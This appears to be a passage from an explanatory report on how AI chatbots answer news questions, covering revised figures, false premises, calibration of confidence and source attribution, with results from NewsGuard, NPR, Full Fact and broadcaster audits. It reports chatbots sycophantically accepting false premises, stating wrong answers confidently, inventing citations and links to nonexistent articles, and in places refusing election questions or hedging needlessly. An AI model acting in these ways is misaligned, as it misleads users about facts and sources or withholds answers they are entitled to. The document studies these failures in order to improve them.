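When the user asks again, the assistant may have to revise its answer, and it should distinguish a figure that has changed from one that was wrong. Someone who asked about the toll in Myanmar twice on 29 March could have received 1,002 the first time and 1,644 the second. Both answers would have been right, and the assistant would only need to mention the earlier figure briefly: "The toll is now 1,644, up from the 1,002 I gave you earlier."

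If the assistant had first said that 10,000 people were dead, it would be misleading to write that the toll "is now 1,644", because the user might think that officials had revised their count downwards. The assistant should say that its earlier answer was wrong, that 10,000 came from the US forecast, and that the official count is 1,644. Reuters has the same rule for its journalists, who must not "disguise or bury mistakes in subsequent updates or stories".

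A correction also has to reach the people who saw the mistake. In February 2021, the BBC's six o'clock television news misreported whether Alex Salmond, giving evidence to a Scottish Parliament committee, thought that Nicola Sturgeon should resign as Scotland's first minister. Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, found in *BBC News at Six* (2022) that the BBC had broken broadcasting rules, including one on correcting significant mistakes on air. The BBC had neither acknowledged nor corrected this mistake on air. An assistant should likewise correct an error in the conversation where it made it.

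The assistant's earlier answer remains in the text that the model reads, and this can keep it from accepting newer reports. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models were less likely to accept a document's answer once they had given their own. When a user returns to a developing story, the assistant should therefore search again and compare the new reports with its old answer, even if the user has not questioned it. It should also check what else it wrote using the old figure. If it helped the user draft an email that morning, for example, it should point out the sentence that now needs changing.

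## Questions that contain a false claim

A user's question can contain a false premise, which is an untrue claim built into the question. For example, a user might ask "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" even though Russian shelling damaged the building. An assistant that starts looking for Ukraine's reasons has already accepted the false claim.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found a false premise in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The share may well be higher for fresh news, because people often ask about stories they have only half heard and can easily confuse a father with his son or the victims of an accident with the survivors.

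Rumours also tend to spread before anyone corrects them. NewsGuard (2025) made this point about June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war and two Minnesota lawmakers were shot. During such fast-moving events, chatbots can repeat false claims before accurate reporting is available.

Searching can make the problem worse, because the query usually takes its words from the question. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery" is a closer match for pages that blame Ukraine than for pages that blame Russia. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a form of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users. The model takes the user's version of events as fact and then gathers material that fits it.

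### True stories with one detail changed

To test this, Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash alter questions about real stories from the BBC's US & Canada service over four days. Each altered question contained one subtle error, such as the wrong person, a wrong date or an invented detail. Each had six answer options, and in the published examples the last is "Insufficient information to answer" or "None of the above".

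One question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California said that all nine missing people had been found dead, then asked who made up "the group of six survivors". The BBC article had described the nine victims as six friends and three mountain guides. One option repeated that description, so a model that found the article and matched the words would choose it. Adding up the people in each option would have revealed the problem, since the first five options each describe nine people, not six.

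Four models each answered 100 questions altered to include a false detail. They had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions, with Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the highest score. The researchers also checked whether each model had explicitly flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

| Model | Flagged the false detail | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
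| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did badly on all four days, scoring between 12% and 28%. The 51-point gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the nine-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude could be.

Noticing the error and choosing the right option were partly separate skills. Claude flagged the false detail in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it chose a wrong option in at least 32 of the questions it flagged. Grok 4 chose the right option at least 11 times without flagging anything. Suzgun and colleagues explain that Grok's search often found the correct information anyway, while Claude spotted the problem but then failed to find the right alternative or marked the wrong option.

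Telling a user that a detail in their question looks wrong may matter more than choosing the right option, because the user can then check the detail even if the rest of the answer is mistaken. If the answer is correct but doesn't mention the error, the user will still believe the false claim.

### What counted as a correct answer

These explanations depend on what the test counted as correct, which the paper describes in more than one way. Its abstract equates accuracy with the "abstention rate", and a figure caption also refers to whether the model abstains. But the description of the method says a model can either reject the false premise or recover the true facts despite it.

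The difference matters for a question dated 19 February 2026, which said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who was born Jesse Louis Burns. That name was among the options, but the intended answer was "None of the above". A model that corrected the mix-up and gave the father's birth name would have had the facts right but been marked wrong.

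GPT-5 did not recognise the false claim. It wrote that the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. was "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", which is true, and then marked "Jesse Louis Jackson". Its answer did not mention that the son was alive.

The question about Project 2025 has the same problem. It asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure, though the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The most useful reply would give the 53% figure and correct the source, but if the model then selected "53%", the test would apparently count that answer as wrong.

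Some of Claude's 32 or more errors could therefore be answers that a user would have found helpful. Similarly, if only the last option ever counted as correct, Grok may have given its 11 or more correct answers without a flag just because it found no support for the other options and chose "Insufficient information". Reading the full replies, rather than just the percentages, would settle this.

Every altered question also contained an error, so a model that always chose the last option would have scored 100% under the strict definition. The test therefore cannot measure how often these models would wrongly challenge a user who had the facts right.

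Suzgun and colleagues present the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday use. The test covered four days of news, all in English, and real users' mistakes may differ from the ones a model invents. The results are still good evidence that a high score on well-formed questions does little to predict how a chatbot handles flawed ones.

### Questions based on propaganda

Chatbots did much better on the real foreign propaganda in NPR and NewsGuard's test. In mid-July 2026, the researchers asked each of six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) two questions about each of 15 false stories. One question was neutral, like "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, like "Why did this happen?"

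To count as a debunk, an answer had to start by giving an accurate yes or no or challenging the false premise. It also had to analyse the claim or its sources accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. Huo reports that the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery.

Some answers also covered where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT responded that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

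Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France shows why the first check matters. The question was whether thousands of soldiers had stayed there illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did add that it had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

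NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if its answer never challenged it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both standards are lenient, since a search engine could pass with one good link among several bad ones and a chatbot could pass with a late caveat like Meta AI's.

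The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's performed better than Bing's but worse than Google's. Google objected that the queries were rare and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

### Before and after a fact check

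Users meet many rumours before any fact-checker has dealt with them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that is also developing a benchmark for chatbots, has tested how chatbots respond at that stage. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards.

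In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Most involved pictures or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real. Assistants also mistook real material for fake. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

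A published fact check often helped. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves after one was published. Grok also used Full Fact's articles to debunk a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model used them to debunk a false story about a confrontation in Parliament.

Other errors remained. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real image from the Artemis II moon mission, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire footage fake. Grok corrected a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he was not the mayor.

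OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces instead of the consumer products. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos. This is a serious limitation, because a model that cannot open the picture may have little to judge by except the caption, which is often the false part. Google said that the models tested were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already available, so the retest does not show what Gemini's users would have read on the first day.

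### From refusing to answering

Chatbots used to avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 and August 2025 audits of ten leading chatbots. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, while answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, saying that chatbots stopped pointing to their training cutoff and treated unreliable pages as credible.

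The table adds June and July from the same series. NewsGuard's June figures come from 330 answers, and its July figures come from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two Augusts, the last column is the total minus the other two columns.

| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
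| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of correct debunks also rose over the year, from 51% to 65%, so NewsGuard's (2025) broader "fail rate", which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. For a rumour about a war or an election, a false answer is usually much worse, because a refusal doesn't add to the user's confidence in the rumour.

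Excluding refusals from the count makes the decline in quality look smaller. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and 18 out of every 69 answers were false, or 26%. A year later, 35% of answers were false. The rate rose 15 points from July to August 2025 alone, so differences between any two months probably depend largely on which claims were circulating. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate for January 2026, the latest in the series, when more than 28% of answers repeated false claims.

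### Why the results differ

Chatbots debunked about 75% of the stories in NPR's test, while GPT-5 got 19% of the altered BBC questions right. NPR ran its test five months later, on newer models, which explains some of the gap, but the two tests also posed very different problems.

When a propaganda story spreads, some pages repeat it and others eventually debunk it. But nobody had written an article explaining that Jesse Jackson Jr. was alive, because Gemini 3 Flash had invented the error for the test. The model being tested had to detect that the question did not match the reports of his father's death. The error was also much easier to miss than the one in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", because the Jackson question was about a name, while the monastery question asks for an explanation of the false claim itself.

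The timing of a question also affects the answer. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its audits test claims in the month they spread, and anyone who repeats an audit later is likely to get different answers because chatbots start to cite newly published debunks. Some of the stories in the NPR test had been circulating for seven months. In the first hours of most rumours, questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Huo cites work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often under these conditions.

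The wording of the question also has a large effect. NewsGuard's regular audits test each claim with three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone who wants to spread the falsehood. NPR's test left out the third kind. Le Chat repeated false claims about the Iran war in 50% of its English answers, according to *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, April 2026). The figure was 60% for leading questions, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. One leading question asked whether Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had bought a Boeing as a "bunker-buster plane" because of the war.

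*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured the effect of wording more systematically, though not on news. The study turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the strongest level. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 2–11% and made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their mistakes sounded more confident.

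### How to answer a question with a false claim

An assistant should first separate what the user is asking from what they are assuming. In the Jackson example, the user asks for a birth name and assumes that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died and that he was 84. The assistant does not need to search for each assumption separately, because a good report will often confirm several. It should focus on claims about recent events and claims that would change the answer.

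The assistant should then check these claims with a neutral query. GPT-5 cited two biographical pages about the son, the kind of result that a search for "Jesse Jackson Jr. birth name" would return. Such pages can give his birth name without showing that the question names the wrong man as having died. A search for "Jesse Jackson death February 2026" would find the news reports, which identify the father as the man who died. For the monastery, the query "monastery damage Ukraine June 2026" does not assume who was responsible. If the claim looks like a rumour, a further search with the words "fact check" may find an article about it.

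Each claim may then be confirmed, contradicted or not found. Keeping the last two apart is essential because models are too quick to reject claims they cannot verify. Wang and colleagues had models judge whether claims taken from questions were true or false. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false claims but also 24% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 69% of the true claims.

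Those errors add up because most questions are sound. Suppose that 13 in 100 questions contain a false claim and that the model checks one claim per question, with the error rates from the Wikidata set. It would then make about

*13 × 0.94 ≈ 12 justified corrections and 87 × 0.24 ≈ 21 unjustified ones.*

Nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be wrong. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the same 13%, the best method overall was to answer directly, with no instruction to look for errors. The assistant should therefore correct the user only when it has a reliable source that contradicts the claim. If it finds nothing either way, it should say so and answer as though the user may be right.

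A correction belongs in the first sentence, before any details that depend on it. The assistant should then answer as much of the question as it can, including the question the user probably meant to ask:

> It was Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, who died at 84. His son, Jesse Jackson Jr., is alive. The elder Jackson was born Jesse Louis Burns and took the name Jackson after his stepfather adopted him.

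A small error needs only a brief correction. If a question wrongly attributes a figure about Project 2025 to the Heritage Foundation, the assistant can reply, "The figure is 53%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, not the Heritage Foundation." If a question asks for an explanation of something that didn't happen, the assistant can describe what did happen. When asked why Ukraine bombed the monastery, it can say that Russia shelled it in June and that pro-Kremlin outlets then blamed Ukraine.

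Users can also ask the assistant to check again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources again, and that the second answer is usually better. An assistant could check its own draft the same way, by asking whether the pages it cites confirm the claims in the question or only discuss the same people.

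## Saying how certain the answer is

Most news answers mix facts that everyone accepts with details that may turn out to be wrong. An answer about a sunken ferry might state that the ship went down on Tuesday, which the coastguard has confirmed, and that the captain was drunk, which only one passenger has said. If the assistant states both with the same confidence, the user cannot tell which one to rely on.

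### How to measure calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

*P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p.*

Researchers test this by asking a model to rate its certainty in each answer with a number. Suppose an assistant answers ten invented questions about the week's news.

| Question | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the new transport minister? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
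| Which city hosted the summit? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Who won the cup final? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| What is the central bank's interest rate? | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| When does the rail strike begin? | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Which company bought the airline? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| How many MPs opposed the bill? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| How much will the new bridge cost? | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| What caused the factory fire? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
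| Who will lead the inquiry? | 50% | No | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared errors. If *f* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over *N* answers

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)².*

Here the squared errors add up to 2.82, so the score is 0.282. Lower is better, and an assistant that expressed no opinion by saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The two confident mistakes, on the interest rate and the strike, account for more than half of the total.

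Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

*ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.*

Three of the five answers given at 90% confidence were right, a gap of 30 percentage points. Two of the three at 70% were right, a gap of about 3 points, and one of the two at 50% was right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the ten answers gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

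The two measures can rank assistants differently. The next table compares three assistants that give the same ten answers, six of them right, but state different levels of confidence.

| What the assistant states | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence levels above | 0.282 | 0.16 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.240 | 0 |
| 90% for the six right answers, 20% for the four wrong ones | 0.022 | 0.14 |

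An assistant that gives every answer the same 60% confidence has a perfect ECE, but that number doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The last assistant is far more useful, although its ECE is nearly as bad as the first one's. A good test should therefore report both measures.

ECE is also unreliable when computed from few answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence will have an ECE of about 0.11 on average, because the number of right answers varies by chance.

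### Does searching make a model over-confident?

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answering from memory, with a search tool, and with a search tool after further training in how to use it. They compared the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong all three times. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% from memory to 90% with the search tool and 95% after the further training. On mathematics problems, where the model could run code, confidence in wrong answers fell, for example from 97% to 87% on one competition's problems.

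Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. Running code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake, while a search returns noisy text. A page on roughly the right subject can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

After search training, the model's wrong answers sounded more certain, but its overall calibration did not necessarily get worse. Its accuracy on the same general-knowledge questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. If its confidence from memory was around 88% for all answers, it was about 72 points too high. After search training, the gap could be at most 57 points, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

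Larger commercial models may have the same problem. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; since updated with tests from August 2026) put 783 factual questions to four models, with and without their built-in web search, and asked for a confidence score each time.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
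| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The figures suggest that all four models' stated confidence became a poorer guide once they could search, but they don't quite support Kale's conclusion that the models became systematically over-confident. If a model's only fault is over-confidence, its ECE cannot be higher than its share of wrong answers, again because confidence stops at 100%. GPT-5 got 9% of the questions wrong with search but had an ECE of 0.17, and the other three models' ECEs were also above their error rates. Either the models underrated some of their right answers or the two sets of figures cover different answers.

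These questions were also about facts from before the models' training cutoffs. Kale wrote another 288 about later changes, such as who runs a company now, but measured only accuracy on those, which was 61–71%.

Karkar and Chopra measured calibration with and without news snippets in their forecasting test. Averaged over four models, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) improved with news from 0.33 to 0.25 on sport and from 0.27 to 0.24 on finance, but worsened from 0.21 to 0.30 on entertainment and from 0.33 to 0.40 on technology. The categories are small, so luck could explain much of this. The confidence scores are also doubtful. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Some models may have given their confidence in "no" when the score is calculated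 from the probability of "yes".

Search clearly helps with a related task, reporting how certain other people are. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked models to identify the level of confidence experts had assigned to scientific claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 49% of the time without search and 89% with it. If the experts' ratings are online, the model may simply have found them. This is still useful for news because good reports often separate what officials have confirmed from what is only suspected. An assistant can pass on that distinction even if it is a poor judge of its own reliability.

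### Three doubts to keep apart

Users can see from a percentage how much doubt there is, but not what to do about it. Doubt about a news answer usually arises because the event may not be settled, the sources may be unreliable, or the search may have missed something.

If the event is still unsettled, as during a vote count, the user can only wait. If the sources are weak, someone may well know the answer, and the user should look for a better report. If the search found too little, a good report may already exist, and the assistant should search again before telling the user that the answer is uncertain.

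Combining these doubts into one figure hides the most useful part. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the event is settled, a 90% chance that the sources reported it correctly and an 80% chance that the search found the latest report. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is

*0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68%.*

"I'm 68% sure" would be well calibrated. But a second search that removed the last doubt would raise the figure to 86%, and a user couldn't tell that from the number alone.

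In an example from the mathematics magazine Plus, ChatGPT reported being "completely certain" that Paris is the capital of France, but only 99% sure that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea. It explained that the country was moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz, and that the move might already have happened without its knowledge. The explanation is more useful than the number because few users would worry about a missing 1%, but the reason shows them exactly what to look up. An assistant with a search tool should check for itself whether the capital has moved.

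Weak sources and weak searches are both common. Kale had two people sort samples of wrong answers to the questions about recent changes. For three of the models, badly worded queries caused 39–45% of the errors and poor or outdated sources 40–48%. In the remaining 11–16%, the model found the right information but didn't use it correctly. (The percentages for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so they are hard to interpret.)

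An assistant that needed several searches has a reason to be less sure of its answer. Kale allowed each model up to two searches. GPT-5 got 81% of these questions right when it searched once and 69% when it searched twice, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. Models search again when the first results are poor, so the second search probably did not cause the errors.

An answer about the ferry could keep the doubts apart like this:

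> The ferry sank early on Tuesday, and the coastguard says it rescued 41 people. Nobody knows the cause yet, because divers have not reached the wreck. One local website says police have arrested the captain, but I found no police statement. I found reports only in English, so local media may have more.

The first sentence needs no hedge. Each of the others gives a different reason for doubt, so the user can see which details may change by the evening and which need another source.

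### An authoritative tone

Answers like this were rare in the EBU and BBC audit. The broadcasters complained about the assistants' willingness to answer everything, their confident tone and how they presented their answers.

The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in that study. In the second round, Gemini refused none of the BBC's questions and Copilot refused one. NewsGuard's audits show a similar decline.

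Most of the questions, such as who the pope is, had an answer that a competent search would find, so refusing to answer them would not have helped users. A low refusal rate becomes a problem when the assistant has no good answer. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini, "like all the summaries", failed to give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and tried to fill the gap with explanation. The evaluator wrote that a good journalist would explain the limits of what is known. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne noticed that assistants kept developing an answer after they had made a mistake in it.

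The tone of the answers didn't warn users that they might be unreliable. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", without attributing this judgement to anyone. Georgia's GPB wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini in particular produced answers that read like polished news articles and created a "dangerous illusion of reliability". A tidy structure and a long list of links can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

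The audit provides many examples of over-confidence but doesn't measure calibration, because it didn't ask assistants for a confidence score and its journalists didn't rate confidence separately. It does show why tone matters, since a fifth of the answers to its core questions had a significant problem with accuracy. Separate BBC research quoted in the EBU's report found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that the risk may grow as assistants improve, because people who rarely see an error may stop checking.

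One cause lies in training, which tends to reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

### Asking the same question every day

Repeating the question is another way to check a confident tone. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the benchmark the fact-checking charity has been developing. It was due in mid-October 2026, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The report's appendix contains the questions, the reference answers Full Fact compared the replies with, and the full analysis.

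People, not software, graded the replies on five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date
- consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes
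- civic responsibility: whether answers to questions that matter for democracy are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented an old figure or policy as current, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits. Several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Answers also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. A few were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

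Inconsistent answers are direct evidence that a chatbot's confidence is misplaced. Suppose a chatbot is asked for the rate of a benefit every day for 70 days. It gives the correct rate on 50 days and an old rate on the other 20, always in the same certain tone. Its accuracy on that question is 71%, so it should sound about 71% sure. Someone who asks only once can't tell that the chatbot gives a different answer on other days.

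A developer can ask a model the same question several times and warn the user when the answers disagree. If four out of five answers agree, 80% is a rough first estimate of the model's confidence. This method catches errors that vary between answers, but if the model repeats the same outdated figure every time, the estimate will be 100%. The developer has to repeat the question within minutes, because over several weeks the correct answer can change, for example when a new benefit rate is introduced.

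Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Open Data Institute also reports "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems, based on CitizenQuery-UK, its benchmark of questions about British public services.

An assistant can fix the mistakes about the four nations by saying which nation a rule applies to, but not by hedging. "Voters may need photo ID" is vaguer than "voters need photo ID" but no more helpful. "Voters need photo ID at local elections in England" is firmer and more accurate. Before adding "may", an assistant should check whether a place, date or definition would remove the doubt.

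### When caution does harm

Assistants can also be too cautious. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) examines 300 answers to 100 questions about the 2024 UK general election. ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered, while Gemini often declined. Voters need answers before polling day, and a refusal may send them to a worse source.

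Constant hedging is a milder form of the same failure. It can make a sound answer hard to find, and users learn to skip the warnings. We can compare three ways of attaching a warning when 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong.

| Where the warning appears | Answers with a warning | Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 100% | 10% | – |
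| On 80% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| On 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 17% | 47% | 2% |

A warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. The middle row is only slightly better. Users would have to check nearly two-thirds of the answers and would find an error in about one in eight of those they checked, so many would soon stop checking. In the last row, users would catch most of the errors by checking about one answer in six, and nearly half of those checks would find an error.

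This is an argument against indiscriminate warnings, but the evidence suggests that well-placed ones work. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study, led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, which found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models and judge answers better when the wording expresses uncertainty. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that when a chatbot expresses low confidence, that is a good sign its answer can't be trusted. These expressions of low confidence are valuable partly because they are rare.

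Developers' rules warn against both overconfidence and needless hedging. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026.

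The ranking implies a rule for when to hedge, although the exact thresholds depend on how much worse each outcome is. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3 points, and the answer has a probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then beats a hedged one when

*p − 3(1 − p) > 0.6p − (1 − p), or p > 83%.*

A hedged answer is better than no answer when 0.6*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 62.5%. Between the two thresholds, the assistant should answer with a hedge. Both thresholds should be higher when a mistake would do more harm, as with a question about where to vote, and lower when it would do little harm, as with last night's football score.

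The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also told models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. This is a good test for news. Whether a minister resigned at 9 a.m. or 10 a.m. rarely matters, so the assistant can leave out the time if its sources give different times. But a person about to drive across a flooded region needs to know that the report that the road is open is six hours old.

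### Finding the right words

Even a model with a reliable estimate of its confidence still has to put it into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes a method for this. It first corrects the model's raw confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to earlier answers already marked right or wrong. In its simplest form, a raw score *s* becomes

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b)),*

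where the fit determines *a* and *b*. The method then looks up hedging language that matches the corrected value, and a model rewrites the answer with it. In the ten invented answers at the start of this section, the assistant was right three times out of five when it said 90%, so a correction based on them would turn "90%" into something near 60% and "the strike begins on Friday" into "the strike will probably begin on Friday".

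For news, such a correction has to be updated regularly with recent questions, since a model may be reliable on election results but not on casualty figures. "Probably" also doesn't explain why the answer is uncertain. A phrase such as "according to the union, which has not yet given formal notice" is longer, but the user learns why the date may change.

One answer from the audit shows how to correct an over-confident tone. When RTVE asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT replied that he "is not only starting a trade war; he has already escalated it". That is a verdict in the assistant's own voice. In early June 2025, a calibrated answer could have been:

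> Yes, in the usual sense of the term. Trump has raised tariffs on goods from China, Canada and many other countries, and China and Canada have responded with their own. In May, the US and China agreed to cut their tariffs on each other for 90 days, so it isn't clear yet how far the dispute will go.

This is still a direct yes. It explains what the yes is based on and expresses doubt only about what happens next, which was the unsettled part of the story.

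An over-hedged answer needs the opposite treatment. Suppose an assistant has just found several current, reliable reports that name the pope, and writes:

> Some reports suggest that Leo XIV may be the current pope, but my information may be out of date. Official sources can confirm who is pope now.

Every hedge here is technically true, but none reflects a real doubt about what the search found. The assistant should write:

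> Leo XIV. He became pope in May 2025, after the death of Pope Francis.

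## Crediting the right outlet for each claim

When an assistant writes "according to the BBC", the user learns how far to trust a claim and where to check it. If the BBC never reported the claim, the phrase misleads the user on both points, even if the claim is true. The BBC may also be blamed for an error it didn't make. Sourcing was the most common serious problem in the EBU and BBC audit, affecting 31% of answers.

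### Links that do not support the claim

The simplest error is to link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim, which journalists at Yle call a "ceremonial citation". ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of its numbers appeared on neither of the two pages it cited. It also told SRF that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article it linked to reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. Both answers could still be right, but the user can't tell from the links.

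One likely cause of wrong citations is that a model can write a sentence from memory and then cite whichever page on the subject the search returned. The link looks right because the subject matches, but the page may not contain the claim.

Other links point to pages that don't exist. ChatGPT gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP links to supposed RTP articles about Tesla, but RTP's online team confirmed that there were no such articles. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a case from CBC, Canada's English-language public broadcaster, in which ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name. Web addresses follow patterns, so a language model can produce a convincing address for a page that doesn't exist. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK warned that an invented link to its site could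 make readers think it had quietly removed an article on a divisive topic.

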